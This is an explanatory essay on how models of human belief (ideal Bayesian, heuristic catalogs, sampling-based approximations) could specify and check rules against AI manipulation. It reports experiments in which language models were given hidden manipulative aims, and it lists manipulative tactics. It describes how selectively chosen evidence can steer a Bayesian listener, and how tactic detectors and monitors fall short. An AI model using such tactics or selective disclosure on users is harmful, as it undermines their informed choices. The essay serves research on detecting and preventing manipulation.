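# Resource-rational and sampling-based models of human belief, and their use in specifying AI manipulation

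## What a rule against AI manipulation needs from a model of the person

AI manipulation is influence by an AI system that changes what people believe or do without their full awareness or consent. Hundreds of millions of people now read AI-generated text every day, and much of it changes their minds harmlessly or for the better. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) collects experiments that measure how much AI changes people's beliefs. In one, short conversations with a language model lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points. In another, AI-written political propaganda moved readers 21.2 points toward its message. The experiments used different measures, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they are of the same order. The report lists the work on conspiracy theories as arguably beneficial persuasion, yet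 a rule that only capped how far an AI system may move a belief would treat it much like the propaganda.

A manipulation specification is a formal condition that an AI system's influence on a person must meet, stated exactly enough for someone to check. Whoever writes one must first decide whether the condition concerns what the system was trying to do, how openly it did it, which tactics it used, or what happened to the person's beliefs.

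### Intent, covertness and tactics

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, even between humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts into three families, which define manipulation as bypassing a person's reasoning, tricking her, or pressuring her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give an influential account of the first kind, which equates manipulation with hidden influence. Their account fits subliminal cues and misdirection well, but not nagging or guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulation even though the target can hardly fail to notice them.

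*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) applies this literature to machines and sorts existing definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. For example, a recommender rewarded for clicks over many weeks can increase its reward by making its users more predictable. An auditor can look for such an incentive by diagramming what affects what in the training setup and searching for a path from the system's actions through the user's state to the reward. However, a system may never act on an incentive it has, and a system without one could still manipulate by chance.

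Intent is meant to separate accidents from systematic behavior. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it can be understood as planning how its behavior will serve some objective, and they state explicitly that this implies nothing about whether it has a mind. Several formal tests for intent exist, but some of their conditions are hard to establish without access to the system's goals and its model of the world, which are not directly visible in language models. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) also points out that an account based on the intention to trick cannot identify manipulation that emerges from a system's automated behavior without anyone intending it. Better tests for intent would not solve this problem.

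Carroll and colleagues agree with those who define manipulation as hidden influence. They argue that a person who knows about the influence and assents to it is being persuaded, and one who knows and does not assent is being coerced, so manipulation covers only the cases where the person does not know. This would make nagging a mild form of coercion, which seems a stretch. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also describes manipulation as influence that often works covertly. But it is hard to measure how unaware a person is, because people can be wrong about how a system works, and asking them whether it influenced them nudges them toward yes.

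A rule about tactics looks easier to enforce, because a checker needs only the transcript. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) takes a similar approach. It treats deception as harmful in itself, on the ground that deception always gets around a person's rational decision-making. But a list of the tactics used in a conversation doesn't show how the conversation affected the person. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with the language model GPT-4o, which was given a hidden aim in some conditions. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers then scored the conversations on nine measures from earlier detection frameworks. Eight had no significant correlation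 with the size of the belief change, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a weak one (0.14). Shen and colleagues add that the detectors may still do their own job well, since manipulative language can fail to change a reader's belief. A large change in belief doesn't prove manipulation either.

Bengio and colleagues report that experts often contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, meaning honest argument that leads people to beliefs they authentically endorse, but that researchers still disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice. Monitoring AI systems for manipulative output faces the same problem, because it also requires a definition of manipulation.

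### Rules about effects

An effect-based specification concerns only the beliefs of the person who receives an AI system's messages, not the system's internals or the style of the messages. Tarsney (2024) argues for this approach in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* because whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions is controversial and will probably stay so, and because a system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous whatever goes on inside it. Tarsney defines a statement as deceptive about some question if it tends to move the listener further from the beliefs she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think. Tarsney reserves "manipulative" for statements that do the same to choices, so the definition of deception is the relevant one for rules about belief.

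The standard is what the listener would endorse, not what is true or rational. Tarsney's reason is that a system that aimed at rationally justified beliefs might conceal evidence about vaccine side effects to bring people to the justified view that vaccines are generally safe, and its developers would in effect be deciding what everyone ought to think.

Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that behavioral definitions of this kind cover simple, fairly harmless cases as well as dangerous ones, and give little guidance to researchers looking for deception inside a model. Berger would require that the system represent the claim as false and act because it wants the person to believe it, with the system's beliefs and wants understood in a thin, functional sense. This objection is serious for someone trying to detect scheming AI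 systems. It has less force against a rule meant to protect the listener, because an innocent error can mislead the listener just as much as deliberate deception.

Effect-based rules have a harder problem because they compare two beliefs, only one of which can be observed. An experimenter can ask the person what she believes after the message, but not what she would have believed if the influence had been fair. Carroll and colleagues considered the obvious substitutes for that second belief. If the baseline is her initial belief, every change counts as harm, including what she learns from the news. The belief she would have reached without the system is a better baseline, but for a recommender "without" could mean random recommendations, posts in order of date, a competitor's product or no platform at all, and each choice involves a value judgment.

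Some recent studies measure a baseline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares people who talked with a model with people who read flip cards. On health topics, a model that was not explicitly instructed to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief people already held, while a model that was so instructed more often reversed their belief. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use four Deliberative Polls as their standard. At these events, members of the public discuss an issue at length and organizers record how opinion shifts. The language models they tested shifted opinion, on the whole, in the same direction as the deliberation did.

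Both designs are sensible, but they cover only the topics and groups they measured. An assistant writes a new message for each person, so a developer who wants to check a message before it goes out needs a way to extrapolate from the measured cases. A human model provides one, as a function from a person's prior beliefs and a message to the beliefs the person then holds. An effect-based rule uses the model in a predictor role, to forecast what the person will believe after the message, and in a benchmark role, to determine what she would believe if the influence on her were fair. The simplest specification requires these two results to differ by no more than some tolerance.

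### Bayes' rule and sampling

All the candidate models discussed below use Bayes' rule or departures from it. The most convenient form of the rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a person about to buy a house thinks the boiler is 50% likely to fail within a year, and an assistant reports that the inspector found rust on it. If 60% of boilers that fail within a year have such rust, and 15% of boilers that last do, the likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4.

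The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so 50% is odds of 1 (one to one). Bayes' rule in odds form is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The person starts at odds of 1 to 1, multiplies by 4, and gets odds of 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 200 such boilers, 100 will fail and 100 will last. Of these, 60 of the failing ones and 15 of the lasting ones have rust, so 60 of the 75 rusty boilers, or 80%, will fail.

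Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim are the logarithm of its odds, so 50% sits at 0, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 adds 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) wherever the person starts. A second, independent piece of equal strength would add another 1.39, taking someone who started at 50% to 94%. The change in percentage points, however, depends on the starting belief. The rust report moves someone at 50% by 30 points and someone at 90% by only 7, though both have used the evidence in full. Persuasion experiments, including that of Shen and colleagues, mostly report percentage points, so a 10-point shift can represent very different amounts of evidence.

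A person can also estimate a probability by drawing instances and counting them, rather than calculating it exactly. To judge the boiler, she might imagine boilers one after another, drop those without rust, and note what share of the rest failed. As the number of draws grows, the share approaches 80%. The typical error is about 18 percentage points with five rusty boilers and 4 points with a hundred, since halving the error takes four times as many draws. With five, she has a 41% chance of landing exactly on 80% and a 33% chance of seeing all five fail and concluding that the boiler is certain to break down. Psychologists who think that people judge probabilities in roughly this way call the remembered or imagined instances mental samples. Sampling can be manipulated in a way that the exact calculation can't, because a vivid story about a flooded cellar can change which boilers come to mind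 while leaving the likelihood ratio at 4.

### One model, two jobs

Suppose the assistant reports the rust in an alarmed tone and adds the flooded cellar, and the person ends up at 95%. A statistical model fitted to thousands of similar conversations might predict exactly that, but it would be useless as a benchmark. It would also give 95% as the result of fair influence, so the difference from her actual belief would be zero and the message would pass, as would any other message whose effect the model predicted. Exact Bayes predicts 80%, which is 15 points too low as a forecast. But 80% is a reasonable estimate of what she should believe given the rust alone, so a rule with a tolerance of 10 points would flag the message.

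The wording of the rule also matters. Tarsney's condition is whether the statement moves the person further from her semi-ideal belief. Suppose the rust is all the relevant information there is, and she would endorse 80% on reflection. The alarmist message moved her from 50% to 95%, so she finished 15 points away instead of 30, and on a literal reading the message passes. A rule that limits how far her final belief can be from the semi-ideal one catches this overshooting, but it also catches a case where she moved only to 67% because she gave honest evidence too little weight. Whether that second case should count against the assistant depends on which benchmark one accepts.

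Real forecasts are much worse than the invented one. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict each participant's final rating from the transcript and the starting belief. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, with typical errors of 20 to 22 points on the 100-point scale. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so the forecasts were hardly more accurate than guessing the average change for everyone. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. GPT-4o did best (a correlation of 0.54) when the assistant had personal information and a harmful hidden aim, but a forecast of how people respond to that assistant would be a bad measure of fairness.

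### Three candidates

The ideal Bayesian observer is a model of a person who applies Bayes' rule exactly, with no limit on computation. Given the prior and the likelihood ratio, it returns 80% regardless of the assistant's tone. Its defenders argue that any other way of updating makes a person's beliefs inconsistent, while its critics reply that no real person reasons this way.

A catalog of heuristics is a list of mental shortcuts and biases, or of tactics that exploit them, with no single theory behind it. One entry is the framing effect, in which patients are more likely to choose an operation when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate, though the descriptions are equivalent. From a catalog, we could predict that the cellar story is likely to push the house buyer's estimate up, but not by how much, and we would have no figure of 80% to compare the result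 with. Under a catalog, influence counts as fair if it involves nothing on the list.

Approximate-Bayesian models describe a person who aims for the Bayesian answer but only approximates it, because her computation is limited. In the Bayesian sampler, people draw a few mental samples and correct the observed frequency with a generic prior, so five failures out of five don't make them certain. Resource-rational analysis starts from the amount of computation a person uses on a judgment and derives her behavior as the best use of it. On this account, the buyer who stops at 67% may be making no mistake, if a closer calculation would take more effort than it was worth. These models are meant to give a number, as exact Bayes does, and also to explain why tone and stories change it.

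The candidate models differ on three criteria. The first is how closely a model's forecasts match what people believe after a message (description). The second is whether the gap between forecast and fair belief is large for manipulation and small for honest argument (benchmark). The third is what a developer or regulator can promise about a system that has passed the check, given that the human model is partly wrong (guarantee). If the check had a tolerance of 10 points and the forecasts missed by 20, they could promise very little about a system that passed.

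## The case for the ideal Bayesian observer

The ideal Bayesian observer has no psychological quantity to estimate, such as how many mental samples a person draws, so a developer cannot pick an estimate that lets a message pass. Two people who agree on the house buyer's prior and on the likelihood ratio of the rust must agree on a final belief of 80%, and neither can defend 95% by saying that this buyer tends to worry about boilers.

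The model's defenders also argue that people ought to update by Bayes' rule, whether or not they do so in practice. The best-known arguments for this concern bets and accuracy.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

The betting argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. It treats a degree of belief as a price, so someone who is 51% sure of a claim should regard 51 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a person is 51% sure of a claim and also 51% sure of its negation. She pays $1.02 for the two bets, and exactly one of them pays $1, so she is certain to lose two cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Anyone whose prices break the laws of probability is open to one. Given some limits on which bets count, obeying those laws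 is enough to avoid one.

That result covers beliefs held at a single moment. David Lewis devised the version for Bayes' rule, which uses bets placed at different times. Take the house buyer before the inspector reports. She thinks the boiler is 50% likely to fail. Given how often failing and lasting boilers have rust, she should put the chance of rust at 37.5%, and the chance of rust and failure together at 30%. Her probability of failure given rust is therefore 30/37.5, or 80%. Suppose, however, that she plans to move only to two-thirds if the inspector finds rust. A bookmaker who knows her plan sells her three bets, each at a price that she considers fair:

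| She wins if | Payout | Price |
|---|---|---|
| the boiler has rust and fails | $100 | $30 |
| the boiler has no rust | $80 | $50 |
| the boiler has rust | $13.33 | $5 |

She has paid $85. If there is no rust, she collects $80 and is $5 down. If there is rust, she collects $13.33, and the bookmaker offers to buy back the bet on rust and failure. That bet now pays $100 if the boiler fails, and since she now puts failure at two-thirds, she thinks $66.67 is a fair price. She accepts, ends up with $80, and is again $5 down. If she had planned to move to 95%, the bookmaker would have taken the other side of each bet and again been certain to win. No scheme of this kind works against a buyer who plans to move to 80%.

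Because she could refuse to bet, many defenders treat the loss as a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that she values the same bet at two different prices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bas van Fraassen objects that the bookmaker has to know her plan in advance, so he has no guaranteed profit from someone who departs from Bayes' rule without having planned to. Gallow considers the argument invalid because it works only if the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another and cover every case, as "rust" and "no rust" do. When they overlap, a bookmaker can exploit even a person who follows Bayes' rule. People who talk to an AI assistant seldom have a neat list of everything it might tell them, so the betting argument supports Bayes' rule less firmly in those conversations than in a boiler inspection.

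### Being closer to the truth

The accuracy argument judges beliefs by their distance from the truth instead of by money. A common measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between each belief and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. Someone who is 60% sure of a claim and 60% sure of its negation scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever is true. Someone who is 50% sure of each scores 0.50, which is better in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the general theorem, which holds for a wide family of such measures. For any set of beliefs that breaks the laws of probability, some other set scores better whatever turns out to be true. This is never the case for a set that obeys those laws.

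The usual argument for updating by Bayes' rule is about expected accuracy. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) summarizes Greaves and Wallace's 2006 argument that a person, judging by her current beliefs, will expect her later beliefs to be most accurate if she follows the rule. The buyer believes that 80% of rusty boilers fail. Her expected penalty on the claim that hers will fail is 0.16 if she moves to 80%, and about 0.18 if she moves to either two-thirds or 95%.

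Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object that accuracy can conflict with evidence. Suppose a person knows that a trick coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, and is 70% confident of heads and 60% confident of tails. Her beliefs are incoherent, yet any set of beliefs certain to have a better Brier score than hers assigns heads a probability other than 70%, the only number her evidence supports. This is a problem for the claim that accuracy alone justifies the laws of probability. But it gives little reason to prefer her beliefs, since she could keep heads at 70% and lower tails to 30%.

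Pettigrew (2020) credits Michael Rescorla with noticing that the standard arguments for Bayes' rule assume that whatever a person becomes certain of is true. This assumption matters more for AI systems, because an assistant can report rust that isn't there and the buyer may become certain of it. Pettigrew offers versions of both arguments that drop the assumption, but they address how the buyer should update on what she has become certain of, not whether she should have believed the assistant.

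### The specification

The ideal observer suggests a simple manipulation specification: after the exchange, the person's belief must lie within a tolerance of the Bayesian posterior on the evidence actually supplied. Write p for her prior probability, L for the likelihood ratio of that evidence, q for her belief afterwards and t for the tolerance. The posterior b and the condition are then

b = pL / (pL + 1 − p)

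|q − b| ≤ t

For the house buyer, a tolerance of 0.1 allows any final belief from 70% to 90%. This rules out 95%, but it also rules out 67%, which is awkward because people often underuse evidence. The story of the flooded cellar changes L only if an assistant would be more likely to tell it when the boiler is going to fail than when it isn't.

A tolerance in percentage points is loose near certainty. If the posterior is 90% and the person ends at 99%, she is only 9 points out, but her odds are 99 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, as though she had received another piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. Stating the condition in log-odds avoids this:

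|log-odds(q) − log-odds(p) − log L| ≤ t

Here the tolerance limits how much evidence a person may in effect add or ignore. If the buyer is 95% confident, her odds are 19 to 1. The evidence supports 4 to 1, so something other than evidence has multiplied her odds by 4.75. If she is 67% confident, her odds are 2 to 1, half what the evidence supports.

The checker still needs values for p and L. The coherence arguments help only a little, because they concern how a person's probabilities fit together and mostly leave open what those probabilities should be. A buyer who sincerely thought rust was irrelevant to boilers could stay at 50% without exposing herself to any Dutch book. To hold her to 80%, the specification must take L from records of real boilers rather than from her own opinions. That is a sensible choice, but coherence doesn't require it, and people will disagree about L on contested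 questions.

### An honest prosecutor and a Bayesian judge

Even a listener who updates perfectly depends on what evidence reaches her. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender who chooses what a rational receiver will learn. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both mistakes, so she convicts when the probability of guilt reaches 50%. Both initially believe that probability is 30%. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the results honestly.

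If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. His best design gives an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then get an incriminating result. The judge knows that half of these 60 are guilty, so her posterior for each is exactly 50%, and she convicts (the model assumes that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favor). She therefore convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent.

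The prosecutor cannot do better than this, because a Bayesian's possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her prior. Here 60% of cases end at 0.5 and 40% end at 0, which averages to 0.3. Since every conviction needs a posterior of at least 0.5, the share of convictions cannot exceed 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other constraint, so for any spread of posteriors with the right average, some investigation produces it. They also show that a sender can gain whenever the receiver wouldn't already do what the sender wants and small changes in her belief wouldn't change her action.

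The judge does not benefit from the investigation. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have decided 70 cases correctly. With the investigation the prosecutor designed, she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, which is also 70 correct decisions. The prosecutor has replaced 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions.

The specification allows all of this. After an incriminating result, the judge's belief in guilt and the Bayesian posterior are both 50%, so the gap is zero and the message would pass even with no tolerance. An assistant working for the seller of a house could steer a buyer in the same way through the tests it recommends, without ever moving her belief away from the Bayesian answer.

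If manipulation has to be hidden, this isn't manipulation, since the judge understands exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Under Tarsney's standard it seems to be manipulation, at least if a fully revealing investigation was available. With all the relevant information, the judge would have assigned an innocent defendant zero probability of guilt, but the incriminating report raised her estimate from 30% to 50%.

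The result changes if the judge doesn't know how the investigation was designed and wrongly treats an incriminating result as proof. The checker can calculate L from the real investigation, in which that result is only 7/3 times as probable for the guilty as for the innocent. The posterior is then 50%, so the judge's belief is 50 points too high and the message fails. If the checker instead used her mistaken picture of the investigation, the posterior would be 100% and the message would pass. "The evidence actually supplied" therefore has to include the true process that selected it. Under that reading, the specification flags concealed selection but allows open selection. Kamenica (2019) restricts the theory to decision makers who understand how the information is generated, but few people know how an assistant decides what to mention. The prosecutor also cannot hide a bad result once he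 has it, whereas an assistant can leave it out.

### Exact inference is too hard in general

The judge and the house buyer had tables of probabilities, but usually a person knows at most how her evidence came about. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, gives the example of an investor who understands the accounting, management decisions and auditing behind a company's disclosure. She has no table of how probable that disclosure would be from a sound company or a failing one. To work this out directly, she would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways those steps could have gone, and 30 yes-or-no steps have more than a billion combinations.

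Clever methods avoid this counting in many cases, but probably not in all. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on each other, is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve thousands of other problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby extended the result to approximate inference in 1993, so allowing a tolerance in a specification doesn't remove the difficulty on its own.

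Liu requires the decision maker only to choose the best action, not to compute the posterior. The possible states of the world, the actions and the payoffs are fixed and few. The decision maker receives a signal and a description of the process that generates it. Assuming P ≠ PP (a standard conjecture that certain counting problems have no efficient solution), no efficient method always chooses the Bayes-optimal action unless one action is best in every state. The proof constructs processes whose posterior falls on one side of the decision threshold if more than half of all possible inputs satisfy a logical formula, and on the other side if not. Anyone who always chose correctly would therefore solve that counting problem. The choice is hard even with only two possible signals. Computing exact posteriors must be at least as hard, because the best action is easy to derive from them.

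Settling for a nearly optimal action after every signal doesn't make the problem tractable either. Under the stronger but also standard assumption that P ≠ NP, it is intractable to guarantee anything better than what a person could get by ignoring the signal. Liu finds one general case that is tractable. If the number of possible signals is limited, and good average performance with high probability is enough, the decision maker can simulate the process many times, count how often each signal appears in each state, and act on the counts. Liu presents this as a justification for models in which people learn from samples.

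These are worst-case results, and Liu stresses that particular problems may be easy. But they also suggest that a sender could steer people by deliberately making useful information hard to extract, a possibility Liu raises but does not settle. For example, an assistant might supply every relevant fact in a form that no reader could weigh.

Defenders of the ideal observer can reply that a standard doesn't have to be something people can compute. A wrong sum is still wrong when the numbers are too long to add in one's head. On these grounds, Levy argues in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* for keeping the Bayesian standard as a bar for ideal performance. Levy discusses an experiment in which people watched towers of bricks and judged a tower more likely to fall with its red bricks landing in front of the blue ones than to fall at all. People may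 make this mistake because they save effort by imagining only part of the scene, but Levy argues that this explanation doesn't make the judgment rational. This strictness is useful in a rule against manipulation, because a developer whose system exploited the mistake could not defend itself by saying that the mistake is normal.

Levy adds that approximations to Bayes' rule generally don't meet the conditions of the Dutch book and accuracy arguments, so a model built on approximation needs another justification. Resource-rational analysis has one, but Levy classes it as instrumental because it concerns how well people use limited means to reach their goals, not what their evidence supports. Whether a message left a person with a justified belief is a question about what their evidence supports.

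This reply answers the complaint that the standard demands too much of the listener. It doesn't help the checker, who has to compute or at least bound the posterior and faces the same hardness results.

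## The case for a catalog of heuristics and biases

An auditor who works from a catalog doesn't need to compute a posterior. She reads the transcript and reports each passage that matches an entry, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt. The developer can read the same passage and dispute the match. Neither needs to know the house buyer's prior or what fraction of failing boilers have rust.

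The catalog's defenders can add that it doesn't depend on any theory of the whole mind. The best entries record effects that experimenters have produced in people, so they stay on the list even if the theory that suggested them is wrong. Drug regulators similarly list side effects that appeared in trials even when they don't know how the drug causes them.

### Where the entries come from

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the research program behind most catalogs. They proposed that people judge probabilities with a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which usually work but produce predictable errors, or biases. One heuristic, availability, is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first letter of English words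 or as the third. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 of the 152 people chose the first for most of the consonants, presumably because words are easier to recall by their first letter.

Another shortcut is representativeness, or judging by resemblance. Kahneman and Tversky gave people short descriptions of men drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer. They told some participants that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Both sets of participants read the same descriptions, so by Bayes' rule the first set should have given odds about 5.4 times as high as the second (7/3 divided by 3/7), but their answers were nearly the same. This research program also documented the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two events together as more probable than one of them alone, and anchoring,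 in which people's estimates shift toward an irrelevant number.

The experimenters needed the laws of probability to show that these answers were wrong, but once a bias is in the catalog, an auditor can look for attempts to exploit it without repeating the calculation.

Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, takes a much more favorable view of heuristics, describing the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of shortcuts, each suited to certain surroundings. He judges a shortcut by how well it works in those surroundings. When he and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants, fewer than two-thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, but all of the Germans did. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, and picking the city they recognized worked because people hear more about large cities. Simple rules can also predict better than complicated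 ones. Gigerenzer's group tested a rule that compares two options on the most informative cue and looks at another cue only if the options tie. Across 20 prediction problems, it got 71% of new cases right, against 68% for a multiple regression that used every cue.

If Gigerenzer is right, relying on a shortcut doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong. Suppose an assistant tells a user that most owners of a certain boiler replaced it within ten years. If true, that is useful evidence, though a strict auditor might mark it as social pressure. Fake reviews are a problem because real ones are usually worth following. To tell a real cue from a fake one, the auditor has to find out whether it is as informative as such cues normally are, and she can't do that from the transcript alone.

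### Counting tactics and measuring effects

Researchers at Google DeepMind combined a list of tactics with measurements of belief in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider a question about public policy, finance or health. About two-thirds had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as turning them against a policy. The researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics with half of these people, while for the other half they gave it the goal without any tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The remaining third read flip cards that favored one side.

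Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after, and then had a chance to act on it. In the policy study, they could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a fictitious campaign group.

The list had eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The researchers took them from the taxonomy in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, after asking outside experts which mattered most. They had a language model search the policy conversations for these tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the model talking to the user had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when that model had only the goal.

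The table gives the percentage of people who changed sides, among those whose initial view was contrary to the goal. These percentages are calculated from the study's published counts and odds ratios.

| Topic | Flip cards | Model with goal only | Model with goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, the instructions more than tripled the rate of tactics but raised the share of people who changed sides by only about three percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect on that share was similar in finance but clear in health. The instructions also made people more likely to harden a view they already held about finance (49% against 42%) and health (59% against 50%), though not about policy. The tactics may not have caused these effects, because the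 researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, and people who discussed health with the instructed model also rated it as more knowledgeable and engaging. The instructions made no significant difference to what people did afterwards in any of the three domains.

The results for individual tactics are mixed. People were less likely to move toward the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These correlations are weak grounds for ranking tactics. The researchers corrected them after finding a data-filtering error, and didn't adjust for the number of correlations they tested. They also didn't assign tactics at random, so the model may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

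The study also casts doubt on how easily an auditor can check a transcript. The language model that searched for tactics was about 95% accurate on clear examples. On a harder set, made up largely of responses that an earlier version had flagged, it matched lay raters only 57% of the time. Experts reviewed a small sample, and their agreement was slight with the model (0.15) and no better than chance with the lay raters (−0.05), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

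Some of this disagreement comes from the definitions. The study defines an appeal to fear as exaggerating real dangers or fabricating new ones. To decide whether the story of the flooded cellar exaggerates the danger, an auditor has to know how often failing boilers flood cellars, but the catalog was meant to let her identify manipulation without needing such facts.

The DeepMind researchers regard manipulation as a harm even when it fails, and a developer who agrees should keep counting manipulative tactics. But the developer can't use that count to predict what a person will believe.

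### Showing people the tactics

A catalog can also help the person talking to a chatbot. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes DISARM, an interface that puts a small tag under a chatbot's reply when the reply contains emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When the user opens the reply, DISARM highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic (one of 17, such as flattery or an appeal to authority), and explains how it may be working and what hidden aim it may serve. A summary modeled on a nutrition label shows how many replies used a tactic.

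In the DISARM study, 488 people asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging them toward risky investments. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the aim on a 100-point scale without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction.

This is a large effect, but DISARM had the model plan which tactic to use before each reply and displayed that plan, which an outside auditor would not have. Two team members also tried detecting the tactics from the text, labeling 100 replies by hand. They agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more than expected by chance.

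DISARM also warned people that the chatbot could be manipulative and revealed the chatbot's hidden aims, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of naming tactics. Because every participant talked to a manipulative model, the experiment also can't show whether the same tags would turn people against honest advice if applied to it by mistake.

### The European Union's prohibition

The European Union's AI Act describes manipulative techniques and also sets conditions on their effects. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that employs subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The prohibition applies only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise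 have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. It has the same conditions about distorted behavior and significant harm as Article 5(1)(a), but doesn't mention informed decisions. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, authorities have to assess each case individually.

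The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat the conditions for the ban as cumulative, so using a manipulative technique alone does not break the law. They also leave lawful persuasion outside the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully". The guidelines are not binding and leave the authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice.

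A catalog would help a regulator with only part of the case. Suppose the alarmed assistant persuades the house buyer to replace the boiler at a ruinous price. The transcript may establish the technique, but the regulator must also show that she would not have bought the new boiler otherwise. If she would have bought it at 80% confidence, pushing her to 95% did not change her decision. The regulator needs a human model to work that out. The list of vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) is no substitute, because it covers particular groups and not everyone who shares the biases that Tversky and Kahneman found in nearly all people.

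### Where a list runs out

A plain list of biases has no magnitudes, so it can't show whether a message stays within a tolerance of 10 points. Sometimes it doesn't even give a direction. After a run of reds at roulette, many people expect black (the gambler's fallacy), but after a basketball player makes several shots in a row, many expect another (belief in the hot hand). Researchers have traced both to representativeness. If an assistant mentions that a fund has risen five years in a row, a catalog that contains both biases is consistent with an investor expecting either a sixth good year or a fall. Catalogs also include both underreaction and overreaction to evidence.

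Gigerenzer argued in 1996 that labels like representativeness are too vague to rule anything out. Kahneman and Tversky replied that experimenters can measure representativeness separately, by asking people how typical a description is, and then test whether those ratings predict people's probability judgments. That works for the descriptions of engineers and lawyers in their experiments, but an auditor would need such a measurement for every new message.

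Even a bias with a clear direction may depend on how a problem is presented. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that people reached the Bayesian answer 16% of the time when problems gave percentages and 46% of the time when the same problems gave counts. A catalog entry that records only that people neglect base rates omits this effect of format.

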